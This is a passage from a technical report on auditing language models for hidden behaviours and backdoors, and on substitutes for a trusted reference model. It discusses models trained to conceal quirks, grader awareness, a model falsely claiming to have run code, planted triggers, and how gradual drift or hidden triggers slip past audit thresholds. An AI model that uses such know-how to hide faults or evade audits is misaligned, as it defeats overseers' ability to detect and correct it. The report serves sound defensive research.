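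The decreases are more convincing than the increases. The transcripts came from situations where a post-trained model had already gone wrong, so the selection makes that model look worse. Anthropic acknowledges that the base model's results are also hard to interpret, because it was continuing a transcript that might already have contained subtle misconduct.

The researchers could not explain the changes by looking at which features had risen or fallen. A feature's effect on behaviour often changed during post-training, and they found no clear relation between that effect and the shift in the feature's activation. In one task, the model had searched for login credentials. Steering against a feature for unsafe code stopped this because the model no longer generated the idea. Steering towards the feature also stopped it, because the model flagged the task as unsafe and refused. A reviewer who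 saw this feature rise between two checkpoints would therefore not know whether the model had become more or less careful.

In some cases, the researchers had more success with a much simpler method, searching the training data for phrases and commands from the bad behaviour. They found examples that had directly reinforced it. An outside auditor with both checkpoints but no training data could not have run this search.

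Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 tracks grader awareness, the model's internal representation that something will grade its work, across a series of checkpoints. The researchers used natural language autoencoders to count how often the model only registered that a grader exists and how often it considered how to satisfy the grader. As a third measure, another program searched the model's written reasoning for references to instructions that did not exist.

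All three measures rose during training, mainly in coding tasks that Anthropic had classed as easier to exploit. The comparison therefore links the change to particular tasks as well as to a period of training. The program that checked the written reasoning flagged far fewer cases than the autoencoders, so most of the awareness would not have been visible in the text.

Anthropic also tried to measure grader awareness with sparse autoencoders and failed, possibly because their dictionaries contained no suitable feature. The method that found the fake-content features in Sonnet 4.5 could therefore have missed this change. Suppressing grader awareness mostly changed how the model communicated and did not seriously increase misconduct. The experiments used a somewhat different version of the model, and Anthropic isn't confident that the final version developed in the same way.

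### Following features through pretraining

Researchers outside the large companies can study pretraining using models with published checkpoints. Pythia, a family of small language models, has 154 of them, from step 0 to step 143,000. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on 32 of these checkpoints at once, so each feature has 32 directions, one per checkpoint.

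Some features existed in the random starting weights, but most began to form at around step 1,000. Features that respond to the previous word mostly formed between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while those that depend on wider context mostly formed between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Once formed, most features lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints.

Their directions were less stable. Around step 1,000, most features turned nearly 90 degrees from their earlier directions. After that they rotated slowly, and their final directions still resembled those from just after the turn. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) reports a similar pattern in two Pythia models, where features appeared, disappeared and reorganised about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards.

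A network can keep changing after its test score levels off. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) followed how a Pythia model learned to match verbs with their subjects. Accuracy rose from chance, about 50%, to above 90% within the first 4 billion tokens of training, and then levelled off. The features behind it kept changing until training ended at 286 billion tokens.

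To measure this, they estimated how much switching off each feature would hurt the model's preference for the correct verb at each checkpoint. They then divided each effect by the total:

share at checkpoint c = |effect at c| / (|effect at c₁| + |effect at c₂| + |effect at c₃|)

One feature, which detects "man" as a word or part of a word, had 52% of its total effect at 1 billion tokens, 1% at 4 billion and 46% at 286 billion. A reviewer who compared only the last two checkpoints would have thought the feature's role was new. Bayazit and colleagues list the choice of checkpoints as a limitation of their method.

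The date of a change also depends on how one measures it. Given "The keys to the cabinet", a Pythia model at step 1,000 prefers "is" to the correct "are". He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, took the last activation from that checkpoint and decoded it with the output layer of the finished model, which preferred "are". A token's logit is the product h · w of the last activation h and the token's row w in the output layer. Between two checkpoints it therefore changes by

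Δℓ = Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw

A correct answer can appear because h has improved, because w has, or both. So the checkpoint at which correct answers first appear may show when the output layer learned to express something the network already represented. He and colleagues also trained small models that differed only in how fast the output layer learned. The answers caught up with the activations sooner when the output layer learned faster, but the team trained each model only once.

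This is mainly a problem for dating changes that happen early in pretraining. In Pythia, the output layer reorganised between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through pretraining. It matters less for late post-training checkpoints, such as those of Sonnet 4.5.

### Can many small changes add up to trust?

If a developer compares each checkpoint only with the one before it, small changes can add up without any review finding a worrying one. When each step changes some measurement by less than a threshold τ, n steps can change it by almost nτ. The last checkpoint may therefore be less safe than the first, even though the developer approved every step.

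In an invented example, a reviewer monitors 256,000 features. Between checkpoints, harmless training randomly shifts each feature's average activation, with a standard deviation of 0.01. An alarm set at three standard deviations would flag about 700 harmless features at each checkpoint, so the reviewer sets it at five, or 0.05.

One feature, for concealing mistakes, also drifts upward by 0.02 per step. Over 20 steps, the chance that it never sets off the alarm is about 97%. Meanwhile its average activation rises from 0.10 to about 0.50. Random movements partly cancel, so their total grows with √n, while the drift grows with n:

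| Steps between the two checkpoints | Drift | Standard deviation of random movement | Alarm level (five standard deviations) | Drift above alarm level? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.050 | No |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.022 | 0.112 | No |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.032 | 0.158 | Yes |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.045 | 0.224 | Yes |

The same thing can happen to a feature's direction. If it turns 5° the same way at every step, neighbouring checkpoints have a cosine similarity of 0.996, but after 18 steps the direction is at right angles to where it began. If each turn went a random way instead, the similarity to the original direction after 18 steps would typically still be about 0.93. Steady drift is a realistic concern because training pushes in a consistent direction when it keeps rewarding the same thing.

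The reviewer can catch drift by comparing each checkpoint with much older ones as well as with the last. The longer comparison shows what has accumulated, but it is harder to read because it also includes every intended change made in the meantime. The reviewer therefore also needs the shorter comparison to help work out what changed at each step and why.

Some faults escape detection however far apart the two checkpoints are, such as a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the test text. Two changes that are harmless separately can also cause harm together. One change might make a model better at recognising tests, and a later one might make its good behaviour depend on that recognition. A reviewer who sees only the second change could easily mistake it for an improvement, because the test scores would go up.

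Even perfect reviews would not be enough. Let Nₜ be the set of faults that step t introduces. Then

F(cₙ) ⊆ F(c₀) ∪ N₁ ∪ N₂ ∪ … ∪ Nₙ

If the reviews prove that every Nₜ is empty, then F(cₙ) ⊆ F(c₀). The last checkpoint has no faults that the first one lacked, but it may still have all of the first one's faults, because comparing two checkpoints doesn't reveal a fault they share. The last checkpoint can therefore be trusted only as much as the first, however many reviews there are.

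### Starting from random weights

A developer could try to solve this by starting the chain at step 0. Random weights contain no learned behaviour, so they can't contain a persona, a political bias or a backdoor from poisoned data. If the developer really did draw them at random, F(c₀) contains no learned faults.

Random weights are a clean reference because they contain nothing learned, but this also limits what a comparison with them can show. An untrained network with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives each token a probability of roughly 0.002%, whatever the text. The features that Ge and colleagues found at step 0 respond to particular tokens, which the network can already tell apart because each one starts with its own random vector. Comparing a finished model with this reference is like comparing a finished chip with a blank silicon wafer, where every transistor is a difference and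 the inspector still has to work out what each one does.

Splitting training into small steps doesn't reduce the total amount to be explained. Pythia has 154 public checkpoints, and the 153 comparisons between neighbours would together still have to account for everything the model learned. The earliest would be the hardest, because features change fastest then, and Bayazit and colleagues found that features from early checkpoints are generally harder for people to interpret.

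When a comparison starts from a later checkpoint, there are fewer changes to review, but more of the model has to be taken on trust. Anthropic's comparison for Sonnet 4.5 started early in post-training, so it could not detect anything that the model had acquired in pretraining and that post-training had left unchanged.

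## What can replace a missing reference model?

Someone who downloads a finished model may not have its base or any earlier checkpoint, or may have no reason to trust them. Chip testers who lack a trusted reference chip compare one part of a chip with another, or the same chip at different times. Researchers have tried similar substitutes for networks, but these still require trust in something else, such as an unrelated model or a set of clean prompts.

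### A model from another family

An unrelated model is easy to obtain. If its developer used different data and training, it probably shares fewer faults with the suspect than a base model does. But unrelated models differ in many harmless ways, and an auditor can't compare their activations number by number.

A crosscoder can learn one dictionary for both models, but it favours shared features. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* introduces a variant designed to counter this, the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder. Before training starts, the researchers divide the dictionary into features for model A, features for model B and shared features. Apart from an auxiliary term, the loss is

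L = ‖a_A − â_A‖² + ‖a_B − â_B‖²

where the crosscoder builds â_A only from A's features and the shared ones, and â_B only from B's features and the shared ones. A feature reserved for A therefore has no direction in B at all. In a standard crosscoder, exclusivity is a matter of degree. When the researchers trained one on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the 500 features that leaned most towards Llama had an average relative norm of 0.89, not 1.

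To test the new design, the researchers simulated a pair of models whose differences they already knew. The pair had 2,048 concepts between them, and each model had about 51 that the other lacked. The researchers also applied a random transformation to the second model's concepts to imitate the mismatch between real architectures. The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, especially when the dictionary was too small to hold every concept, as is probably the case with a real network. It usually raised more false alarms too. Some were shared concepts wrongly marked as exclusive, and others matched no concept at all.

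The paper argues that this is a good trade for a safety audit, because an auditor can check a false alarm and dismiss it, but can't check a feature that never appeared. That seems right as long as somebody has time to check. Reserving 5% of about 131,000 features creates thousands of exclusive places, and training will fill most of them whether or not the models differ in that many ways. On real models, most exclusive features did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. The researchers had to use automatically written descriptions to pick out the worrying ones, then steer with them to see whether they affected the model's behaviour.

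### Why neither Qwen nor Llama is the standard

The comparison of Qwen with Llama produced the two political features mentioned at the start of this report, and steering showed that both affect what the models write. Without steering, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening its feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party made it write something close to propaganda, and weakening it led to a more truthful answer. Strengthening Llama's feature for American exceptionalism made it firmly assert American superiority, where it had previously given a balanced answer.

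The researchers also checked exclusivity without the crosscoder. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate each feature's direction. They then steered both models and had a language model rate how similar the effects were. Both political features got the highest possible score for exclusivity. This means only that Llama has no matching direction with the same effect, not that it knows nothing about the Chinese Communist Party.

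If an auditor treats Llama as golden, Qwen's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party counts as an added fault, and its lack of American exceptionalism counts as a missing feature. If the auditor treats Qwen as golden, Llama's American exceptionalism becomes the added fault. The loss gives no reason to prefer either choice, because swapping the two models' labels doesn't change it.

To decide, the auditor needs a standard from outside both models. For the Tiananmen question, that standard is the historical record. The answer with the feature weakened is better because it matches the record more closely, not because it is more like Llama's. American exceptionalism is harder to judge this way because much of it is a matter of values. An auditor would need a policy on political balance, and people will disagree about it.

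Models from different families can also share faults. When the researchers compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, they again found a feature for alignment with the Party, this time in the DeepSeek model. DeepSeek built that model on Qwen. If an auditor had compared it with Qwen3-8B, assuming that another company's model would be independent, the feature might well have appeared among the shared ones. Shared training data creates the same problem. If two developers collect the same poisoned web pages, both models may have the backdoor.

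In the second comparison, the researchers also found a feature they had not expected, which controls refusals on copyright grounds in GPT-OSS-20B. Strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. This feature is better evidence than the political features that the method can discover unknown differences, because earlier work had led the researchers to look for the political ones.

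The results vary somewhat between training runs. In five runs with different settings or random seeds, the broad feature for alignment with the Party appeared every time, and the one for American exceptionalism appeared four times. Narrower features, such as one for China's position on Taiwan, appeared in only two or three runs. An auditor who trains one crosscoder and finds nothing should therefore train a few more.

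### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Another approach uses the suspect model itself as the reference, running it under a changed prompt. To judge how well this works, an auditor needs suspect models whose faults are known but well hidden. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 of them, each with one of 14 behaviours. Some, such as flattery, are obvious in many answers. Others, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation, appear only in certain contexts.

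The researchers trained some models on conversations that demonstrate each behaviour and others on 40,000 documents that describe it. The models often revealed their behaviour when asked, so the researchers used two methods to train them not to, one of which explicitly penalises revealing it. Combining the 14 behaviours with the two ways of teaching them and the two ways of hiding them gives 56 models.

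An investigating agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questions each model and makes ten guesses about what is wrong with it. The agent succeeds if any guess is right, which is a generous rule. It succeeded in 35.5% of cases with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with its best tool. That tool has another language model write many varied openings, which the model being investigated continues as raw text outside its usual chat format.

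That tool needs no reference model, so it is a decent fallback for an auditor who lacks one. But most of the gain came from models trained on documents, where success exceeded 80%. The gain largely disappeared on models trained on conversations and then penalised for confessing. Tools that examine the network's internals did worse overall than the best prompting tools, and steering the suspect model towards honesty reduced the agent's success to 22.3%.

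### Removing the training to conceal

*SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing* describes a way to undo the concealment if the auditor does have the base model. It relies on how Sheshadri and colleagues built their suspects. They used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and learns a correction ΔW to add to each weight matrix. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits such a correction into simple patterns of change:

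ΔW = W_suspect − W_base = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each u and v describes a pattern, and each σ gives its strength, with the strongest first. The method, called SVD rank truncation, keeps only the first pattern and adds it back to the base:

W_truncated = W_base + σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ

The auditor then asks the truncated model about its quirks. This makes sense only if one pattern dominates, which the auditor can check with the stable rank, (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁². If the strengths are 10, 3 and 1, for example, the stable rank is 110/100 = 1.1, so the first pattern accounts for nearly all of the change. In the AuditBench model that the post examines most closely, most matrices had a stable rank between 1 and 2.

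The hope is that the strongest pattern holds the hidden behaviour and the weaker ones hold the training to conceal it. According to the post, this is speculative, and there is no strong theoretical reason for training to separate the two so neatly. AuditBench may make the separation easier than usual, because Sheshadri and colleagues trained the behaviour and the concealment as separate corrections and then added them together.

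In the test, each truncated model answered 15 general questions about its quirks, and GPT-5 read the answers and made ten guesses.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Confession rate before training to conceal | Success with SVD rank truncation |
|---|---|---|
| From documents describing it | 59% | 85–98% |
| From conversations demonstrating it | 10.5% | 18–38% |

The results in the top row are excellent, but those in the bottom row are no better than the baseline. The middle column suggests why. Even perfect truncation would only restore the model as it was before it learned to conceal, and a model trained on conversations could rarely describe its behaviour even then.

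The method also depends on the model having a single behaviour to find. On the model with 52 biases from the auditing game described earlier, keeping one pattern revealed none of the biases. Keeping two or three patterns revealed three biases, and with three patterns the agent also started to suspect that reward models were involved. An auditor would have to guess how many patterns to keep, and the more they keep, the more of the concealment comes back.

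### The suspect model under a prompt

SVD rank truncation can't help an auditor who lacks the base model, because there are no base weights to subtract. A later paper, *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026), pairs SVD rank truncation with adversarial decoding, which works on logits instead of weights. As the suspect model generates text, adversarial decoding amplifies the differences between that model's logits and those of a reference, much as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

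Adversarial decoding doesn't need the base model as its reference. An auditor can instead make a reference by giving a model a safety prompt, which takes no training and no second set of weights, and the paper reports that the method also works with this kind of reference. On AuditBench, adversarial decoding did about as well as SVD rank truncation, so models trained on conversations are probably difficult for it, as they are for truncation.

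The obvious model to prompt is the suspect itself. For a text x, the comparison is then

Δ(x) = ℓ_suspect(x) − ℓ_suspect(safety prompt + x)

and everything that the prompt leaves unchanged cancels. Suppose a model flatters users in 20% of its answers, but in only 5% when a prompt tells it to be careful and honest. The difference exposes the flattery. If the same model also favours one country in 10% of its answers with or without the prompt, that bias cancels, just as an inherited fault cancels when an auditor subtracts the base.

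So the auditor is relying on the prompt to change the faulty behaviour. Comparing a chip with itself at another time also relies on the trojan changing, but a chip tester can at least run the chip through many states. If a model has learned to behave the same way under every safety prompt, the comparison would show no difference, and wording the prompts more carefully might not help.

*BLOOM-WILT* uses a prompt for the opposite purpose, to elicit a particular misbehaviour. The method uses the model's predictions under this prompt to choose among answers that are equally probable without it. The auditor therefore sees rare misbehaviour sooner, in answers the model could plausibly have given anyway. The auditing model also revises its questions between rounds, based on earlier scores. Across four models and eight behaviours, the method beat the baseline auditor in 30 of 32 cases, and it changed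 which models looked safest. However, the auditor has to choose the behaviour before writing the prompt, so the method is better suited to measuring a suspected fault than to discovering an unknown one.

### How easily the suspect learns a behaviour

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) measure how much training it takes to bring out a behaviour. They reason that a model which already shows the behaviour in some hidden context should need less training to show it everywhere than a model that has never shown it.

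The auditor collects a few hundred blatant examples of the behaviour and trains the suspect on them for about 100 steps, letting only a random fraction p of the trainable weights change. Another language model scores how strongly the suspect now shows the behaviour on new prompts. The result is

recovered share = (score after training a fraction p) / (score after training all the trainable weights)

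A share near 1 means that a small fraction of the weights was almost enough. The share differs between models with and without a hidden behaviour only at intermediate fractions, mostly when 3% to 25% of the weights can change. With too few weights, no model learns anything, and with too many, every model learns the behaviour.

Kane and colleagues first made five versions of Qwen3-8B that misbehave only when the system prompt indicates that nobody will review the answers, and five controls that always behave well. Ten standard attacks, such as writing the start of the model's answer for it, could not separate the two groups. With 5% of the weights trainable, all five misbehaving models learned to show their misbehaviour more strongly than their controls did.

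Kane and colleagues also tested a fault that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it cannot run any. They saw no sign of this on their own test prompts, and only a very large search by another team had found prompts that trigger it. The same search found none that made the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. When 5% of the weights could change, the recovered share was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for each of the other two behaviours. This is probably the study's most encouraging result for an auditor, because the test found the fault without the prompts that trigger it.

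Kane and colleagues next tried the test on seven AuditBench models that had been trained on conversations and then penalised for confessing, the kind SVD rank truncation fails on. The test separated all seven from Qwen3-14B, even though the training examples were related to each hidden behaviour but did not match it exactly. This task was easier than the one the AuditBench agents face, because Kane and colleagues already knew what to look for and had picked models that showed their behaviour clearly.

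An auditor can learn little from a recovered share of 0.64 without knowing what share is normal. Kane and colleagues get the normal share from control models, which they believe lack the behaviour, or from control behaviours, which they believe the suspect lacks. In the AuditBench test, the control was Qwen3-14B, the base model of all seven suspects, so the base model again served as the reference, as a golden chip does in chip testing.

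Control behaviours avoid the need for a second model, but the auditor must assume that the compared behaviours are about equally easy to learn. One experiment compared how easily Gemma 3 27B learned to express distress, a known tendency, with how easily it learned to answer English questions in Greek or to mention birds in almost every sentence. A model with no hidden tendency might also learn some of these behaviours faster than others. Dividing each score by the score after full training corrects for how completely a model can learn a behaviour, but not for how quickly it learns it.

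Kane and colleagues say they have not established how often the test misses a hidden behaviour or reports one that isn't there. The test also doesn't reveal what triggers the behaviour, so a developer who gets a positive result still won't know when the model will misbehave.

### The clean model in a "knowledge-free" test

Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, use the same principle to look for backdoors. They found that a model with backdoors learns a new one more readily than a clean model does. They call their defence knowledge-free, meaning that it needs no information about the trigger or the planted response. They also criticise earlier defences for depending on clean reference models.

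But their own detection test has a clean reference model in it. The auditor prepares probe data with an artificial trigger and measures the loss of two models on it, the suspect and a clean baseline. The suspect counts as backdoored if

L_clean − L_suspect > τ

where τ is a threshold. Suppose the clean model's loss is 5.0, the suspect's is 4.2 and the threshold is 0.5. The gap is 0.8, so the suspect fails. If the supposedly clean model has a backdoor too and its loss is 4.3, the gap shrinks to 0.1 and the same suspect passes.

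Rachapudi and colleagues describe a separate step for removing backdoors that doesn't use the clean model. It teaches the suspect model some unrelated facts and then makes it unlearn them, which also removes most backdoors. On three models, the better version cut the rate at which triggers worked from more than 90% to about 1%. But the full procedure applies this step only to models that the detection test has flagged, so an auditor with a bad baseline might never use it.

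The evidence for the detection test is also thin. Rachapudi and colleagues planted nine backdoors in a small Llama model, then compared its loss with a clean model's while both learned a tenth. The gap was clear at first but closed within about 20 steps. It was about as large when the suspect model had fewer backdoors. But the planted backdoors and the new one came from the same probe data, so they were probably much alike. A real attacker's backdoor might not make this kind of probe any easier to learn. Rachapudi and colleagues also don't report how much the loss varies between clean models, which a tester would need to know to set τ, just as a chip tester needs to know how much process variation to expect between clean chips.

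A reference was still needed because a loss, like a power reading, means little without a clean value to compare it with. It is therefore worth checking where the threshold comes from in any test said to need no reference.

### Checking prompts as they arrive

Testing a model before it goes into use also has a limit, because under standard cryptographic assumptions an attacker can plant some backdoors that no efficient test of the model alone can find. Two recent methods instead examine each prompt when the model receives it, so that the attacker has to supply the trigger.

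Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, developed one called UNMASK. Masked diffusion models start with an answer made entirely of blanks and fill in many of them at each step, rather than writing from left to right. They can also fill in a blank anywhere in the prompt, and UNMASK uses this ability to test every prompt token in two ways.

The method first blanks out the token and measures how much the predicted answer changes. This is the token's influence. It then asks how well the rest of the prompt explains the token. Let c be the probability that the model gives the token when it can see the rest of the prompt, and m the probability when the whole prompt is blank. Then

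independence = m / (m + c)

suspicion = influence × independence

A trigger should score high on both, because it controls the answer and has little to do with the words around it. These numbers are invented:

| Token | c | m | Independence | Influence | Suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" in a question about France | 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 3 | 0.03 |
| A stray word with no effect | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.015 |
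| A stray word that is a trigger | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.75 | 4 | 3 |

Every number in the table comes from the suspect model, so the test needs no clean model. It should also work equally well whether the attacker planted the backdoor during fine-tuning or long before, an advantage over subtracting a base model.

Wang and colleagues tested UNMASK in 40 settings, covering two kinds of attack on four models. On average, it detected 99.3% of the prompts containing a trigger, with a false-positive rate of 5%. The best of seven methods adapted from other kinds of model detected 54.8%. UNMASK also nearly always identified the right token. Retraining each model to ignore the trigger cut the attacks' success rate from 95% to 1%.

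This is very strong detection, but a 5% false alarm rate is high for a service with many users. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, UNMASK will flag about 500 harmless prompts for each real one. UNMASK also can't show that a model is clean. Its threshold is set so that 5% of known clean prompts exceed it, so it will flag some prompts on any model. On models without a backdoor, it flagged between 5.2% and 7.6% of prompts.

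The method now relies on those prompts being clean instead of on a trusted reference model. In one test, Wang and colleagues set the threshold at the third-highest score among 50 of these prompts. If three of the 50 had contained the trigger, the threshold would have risen to about the level of triggered prompts' scores, and the test could have missed many real attacks.

An attacker might also choose a trigger that fits its surroundings. The method still detected ordinary words such as "please" and usually detected triggers made of several tokens. Wang and colleagues simulated an attacker who trains the backdoor to have less influence on the first predictions, but this mostly stopped the backdoor from working. A topic or situation used as a trigger would be harder to find by blanking out one token at a time. The method doesn't carry over directly to ordinary language models, which can't fill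 in a blank in the middle of a prompt.

### Comparing a prompt with trusted examples

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a test that works on ordinary language models and image classifiers. Its reference is a small set of trusted examples on which the model is known to work normally. For each new input, the test checks whether the model seems to be using the same internal mechanisms as it does on those examples.

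To find out, Keenan and colleagues make many copies of the model with slightly altered weights and record each copy's loss on the trusted examples and on the new input. For the new input they have no correct answer, so they use the loss on the answer the original model gave. If two inputs rely on the same machinery, a change that harms one should usually harm the other, and their losses will rise and fall together. Here are invented losses for four altered copies:

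| Input | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | Correlation with trusted example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted example | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | – |
| New clean input | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| New input with a trigger | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |

By default, the score is the average correlation with all the trusted examples, and a low score is suspicious. Keenan and colleagues also give a reason to expect this pattern. Ordinary testing would catch a backdoor that noticeably affected ordinary answers, so a successful one has to depend on changes to the weights that ordinary answers hardly use.

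On language models, they compared the method with four others that look for unusual activations. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen triggered prompt looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Backdoor in a small Gemma model | Best activation method | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag triggers an insult | 0.972 | 1.000 |
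| A biography of a software engineer triggers an insult | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Trained to look normal to activation tests | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The middle row matters most here because the model has to infer the trigger from the text, and no single odd word reveals it. On image classifiers, the method also did better than seven existing defences, scoring 0.93 on a measure that combines stopping attacks with preserving accuracy, while the next best scored 0.83.

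It takes much more computation than looking at activations, and Keenan and colleagues suggest using it as a second check on inputs flagged by a test that needs less computation. It also requires more trust than a list of correct answers would, because the auditor has to believe that the model reached its answers on the trusted examples in the normal way, which is hard to tell from the answers alone. Still, detection declined only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted examples contained the trigger.

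A fault that is always active is a bigger problem. If a bias affects every answer a model gives, it also affects how the model handles the trusted examples, so a new biased answer will still correlate with them. The clustering test for chips misses trojans that are always on for the same reason.

### What each substitute relies on

The table leaves out SVD rank truncation, which needs the base model.

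| Substitute | What the auditor assumes | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| A model from another family | It lacks the suspect's faults, and some outside standard shows which differences are faults | Found political features in Qwen and Llama and an unexpected copyright feature in GPT-OSS, among many irrelevant ones |
| A model under a safety prompt | The prompt changes the faulty behaviour | About as good as SVD rank truncation on AuditBench with the base model as reference, and reported to work with a prompted one |
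| The suspect under a prompt that asks for the fault | The auditor knows which fault to ask for | Beat the baseline auditor in 30 of 32 cases |
| How easily the suspect learns a behaviour | The control models lack the behaviour, or the control behaviours are equally easy to learn | Separated planted and natural faults from controls, with unknown error rates |
| Loss on a new backdoor, compared with a clean baseline | The baseline is clean, and clean models differ little | A clear gap in one small model, with similar backdoors |
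| The suspect's own predictions with a token blanked out | The calibration prompts are clean, and the trigger doesn't fit its context | Detected 99.3% of triggered prompts with 5% false positives, in masked diffusion models only |
| Trusted examples | The model handles them normally, and the fault is not always active | Near-perfect detection of planted backdoors in small language models |

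## Can a trustworthy reference model be built?

Every substitute in the previous section requires trusting some other model, prompt or example. A developer could instead build a reference model under conditions that give people reason to trust it. Chip makers and programmers have both tried this.

A chip buyer can use a trusted foundry, a factory whose staff and procedures the buyer has vetted. If no trusted foundry offers the process a chip needs, the buyer can use split manufacturing, which requires less trust. An advanced foundry makes the transistors and the lowest layers of wiring, and a trusted one adds the upper wiring, which needs less advanced equipment. The advanced foundry never sees the complete circuit, so anyone there who wants to insert a trojan has to guess what most of the gates are for. *Hardware Trojans in Chips*, a 2020 survey, lists split manufacturing as a way to prevent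 trojans rather than detect them.

### Thompson's compiler

Programmers write human-readable source code, and a compiler translates it into an executable, the instructions the computer runs. Someone who reviews the source therefore relies on the compiler to translate it faithfully. The compiler is also a program, usually compiled by an earlier version of itself.

Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described how to exploit this. He changed a compiler's source so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password that opened any account. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this trojan, so he added a second one that recognised when the compiler was compiling itself and inserted both trojans into the new copy. He compiled this source once, installed the resulting compiler and deleted both trojans from the source.

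From then on, the source of both programs is clean, but every compiler built from it is infected, because the only compiler available puts the trojans back. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people from code they did not write entirely themselves.

### Compiling the compiler twice

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a way to detect such a trojan from an idea that Henry Spencer had posted in 1998. It needs an independent compiler. In the simplest case, the suspect compiler's makers say that they used it to compile its own source, and the tester does the following:

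| Step | Compiler used | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Independent compiler | Suspect's source | Interim compiler |
| 2 | Interim compiler | Suspect's source | Rebuilt compiler |
| 3 | None | Rebuilt compiler and suspect | Bit-for-bit comparison |

The interim compiler almost certainly differs from the suspect, since two compilers rarely produce the same machine instructions. But both it and an untampered suspect should behave as the source specifies. Two programs that behave the same way give the same output for the same input, so the rebuilt compiler should match an untampered suspect exactly. If the suspect contains Thompson's trojans, the rebuilt compiler will lack them and the files will differ.

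The independent compiler can be slow or buggy, and can even contain a trojan, as long as nothing in it affects these two compilations. This requirement is easier to meet than the one for a golden chip, which must be free of all trojans. An attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in compatible ways to escape detection.

The method also requires both compilers to interpret the source in the same way, and the compiler being rebuilt to always give the same output for the same input. Wheeler recommends first repeating the original build to see whether it produces the same file. It often doesn't, because many organisations don't record everything that went into the build. An infected compiler can pass this check, so the tester still needs the independent check.

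Wheeler proved that the method works under its assumptions and demonstrated it on four compilers, including GCC, which is large and widely used, and a small compiler with a deliberate corruption. A match shows only that the executable corresponds to the source. If the source is malicious, the files will still match, so someone has to read the source, which is much easier than reading machine instructions.

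### Repeating a training run exactly

In a neural network, the data, code and settings correspond roughly to source code, the training process to a compiler and the weights to the executable. The obvious test is to train again with the same data, code and settings and compare the weights.

Repeating a training run normally produces a different model, even without tampering. A new random seed changes the starting weights and often the order of the data. Even with the same seed, rounding causes differences, because computers round after each addition and the result depends on the order. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Graphics processors add thousands of numbers in parallel, and different processor designs combine them in different orders. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), two runs that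 differ only in effects this small end as meaningfully different models. A mismatch between two models is therefore not evidence of tampering.

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed these differences from the pretraining of a model with 1.6 billion weights. Their software adds numbers in the same order and rounds them by the same rule on every machine. It treats extremely small numbers as zero everywhere because Apple's graphics processors do. It computes each random number directly from the seed and a position, and feeds in the data in the same order however many machines share the work.

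An auditor can replay any training step on an ordinary computer and compare every bit with the published run. The company Gensyn released the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Replaying the whole run on one machine is infeasible, so Gensyn's team proposes that many volunteers check individual steps.

The volunteers would have to cover nearly all of them. If an attacker tampers with k steps and auditors replay a random fraction q of the run, the chance of catching the attacker is about

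1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

With three altered steps and 1% of the run replayed, that is about 3%.

Making a computation exactly repeatable also slows it down. *DASH* (2026) reports that making the attention operation deterministic can cut its throughput by up to 37.9%, and offers a schedule that recovers some of the loss. Even so, it describes bit-identical training as increasingly standard in industry, and DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese model, has a fully deterministic training system. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact reproducibility a tractable engineering problem. That seems right, but most deterministic systems are guaranteed to give the same result only on the same hardware, so an outside auditor would need the developer's type of machine as well as the developer's data.

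### Checking a training record

Most existing models come from runs that nobody can repeat exactly. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed checking the developer's record of such a run. The developer gives a verifier the data in order, the code, the settings and the checkpoints W₀, W₁, and so on. The verifier retrains from one checkpoint to the next, obtaining Ŵᵢ instead of the recorded Wᵢ, and computes

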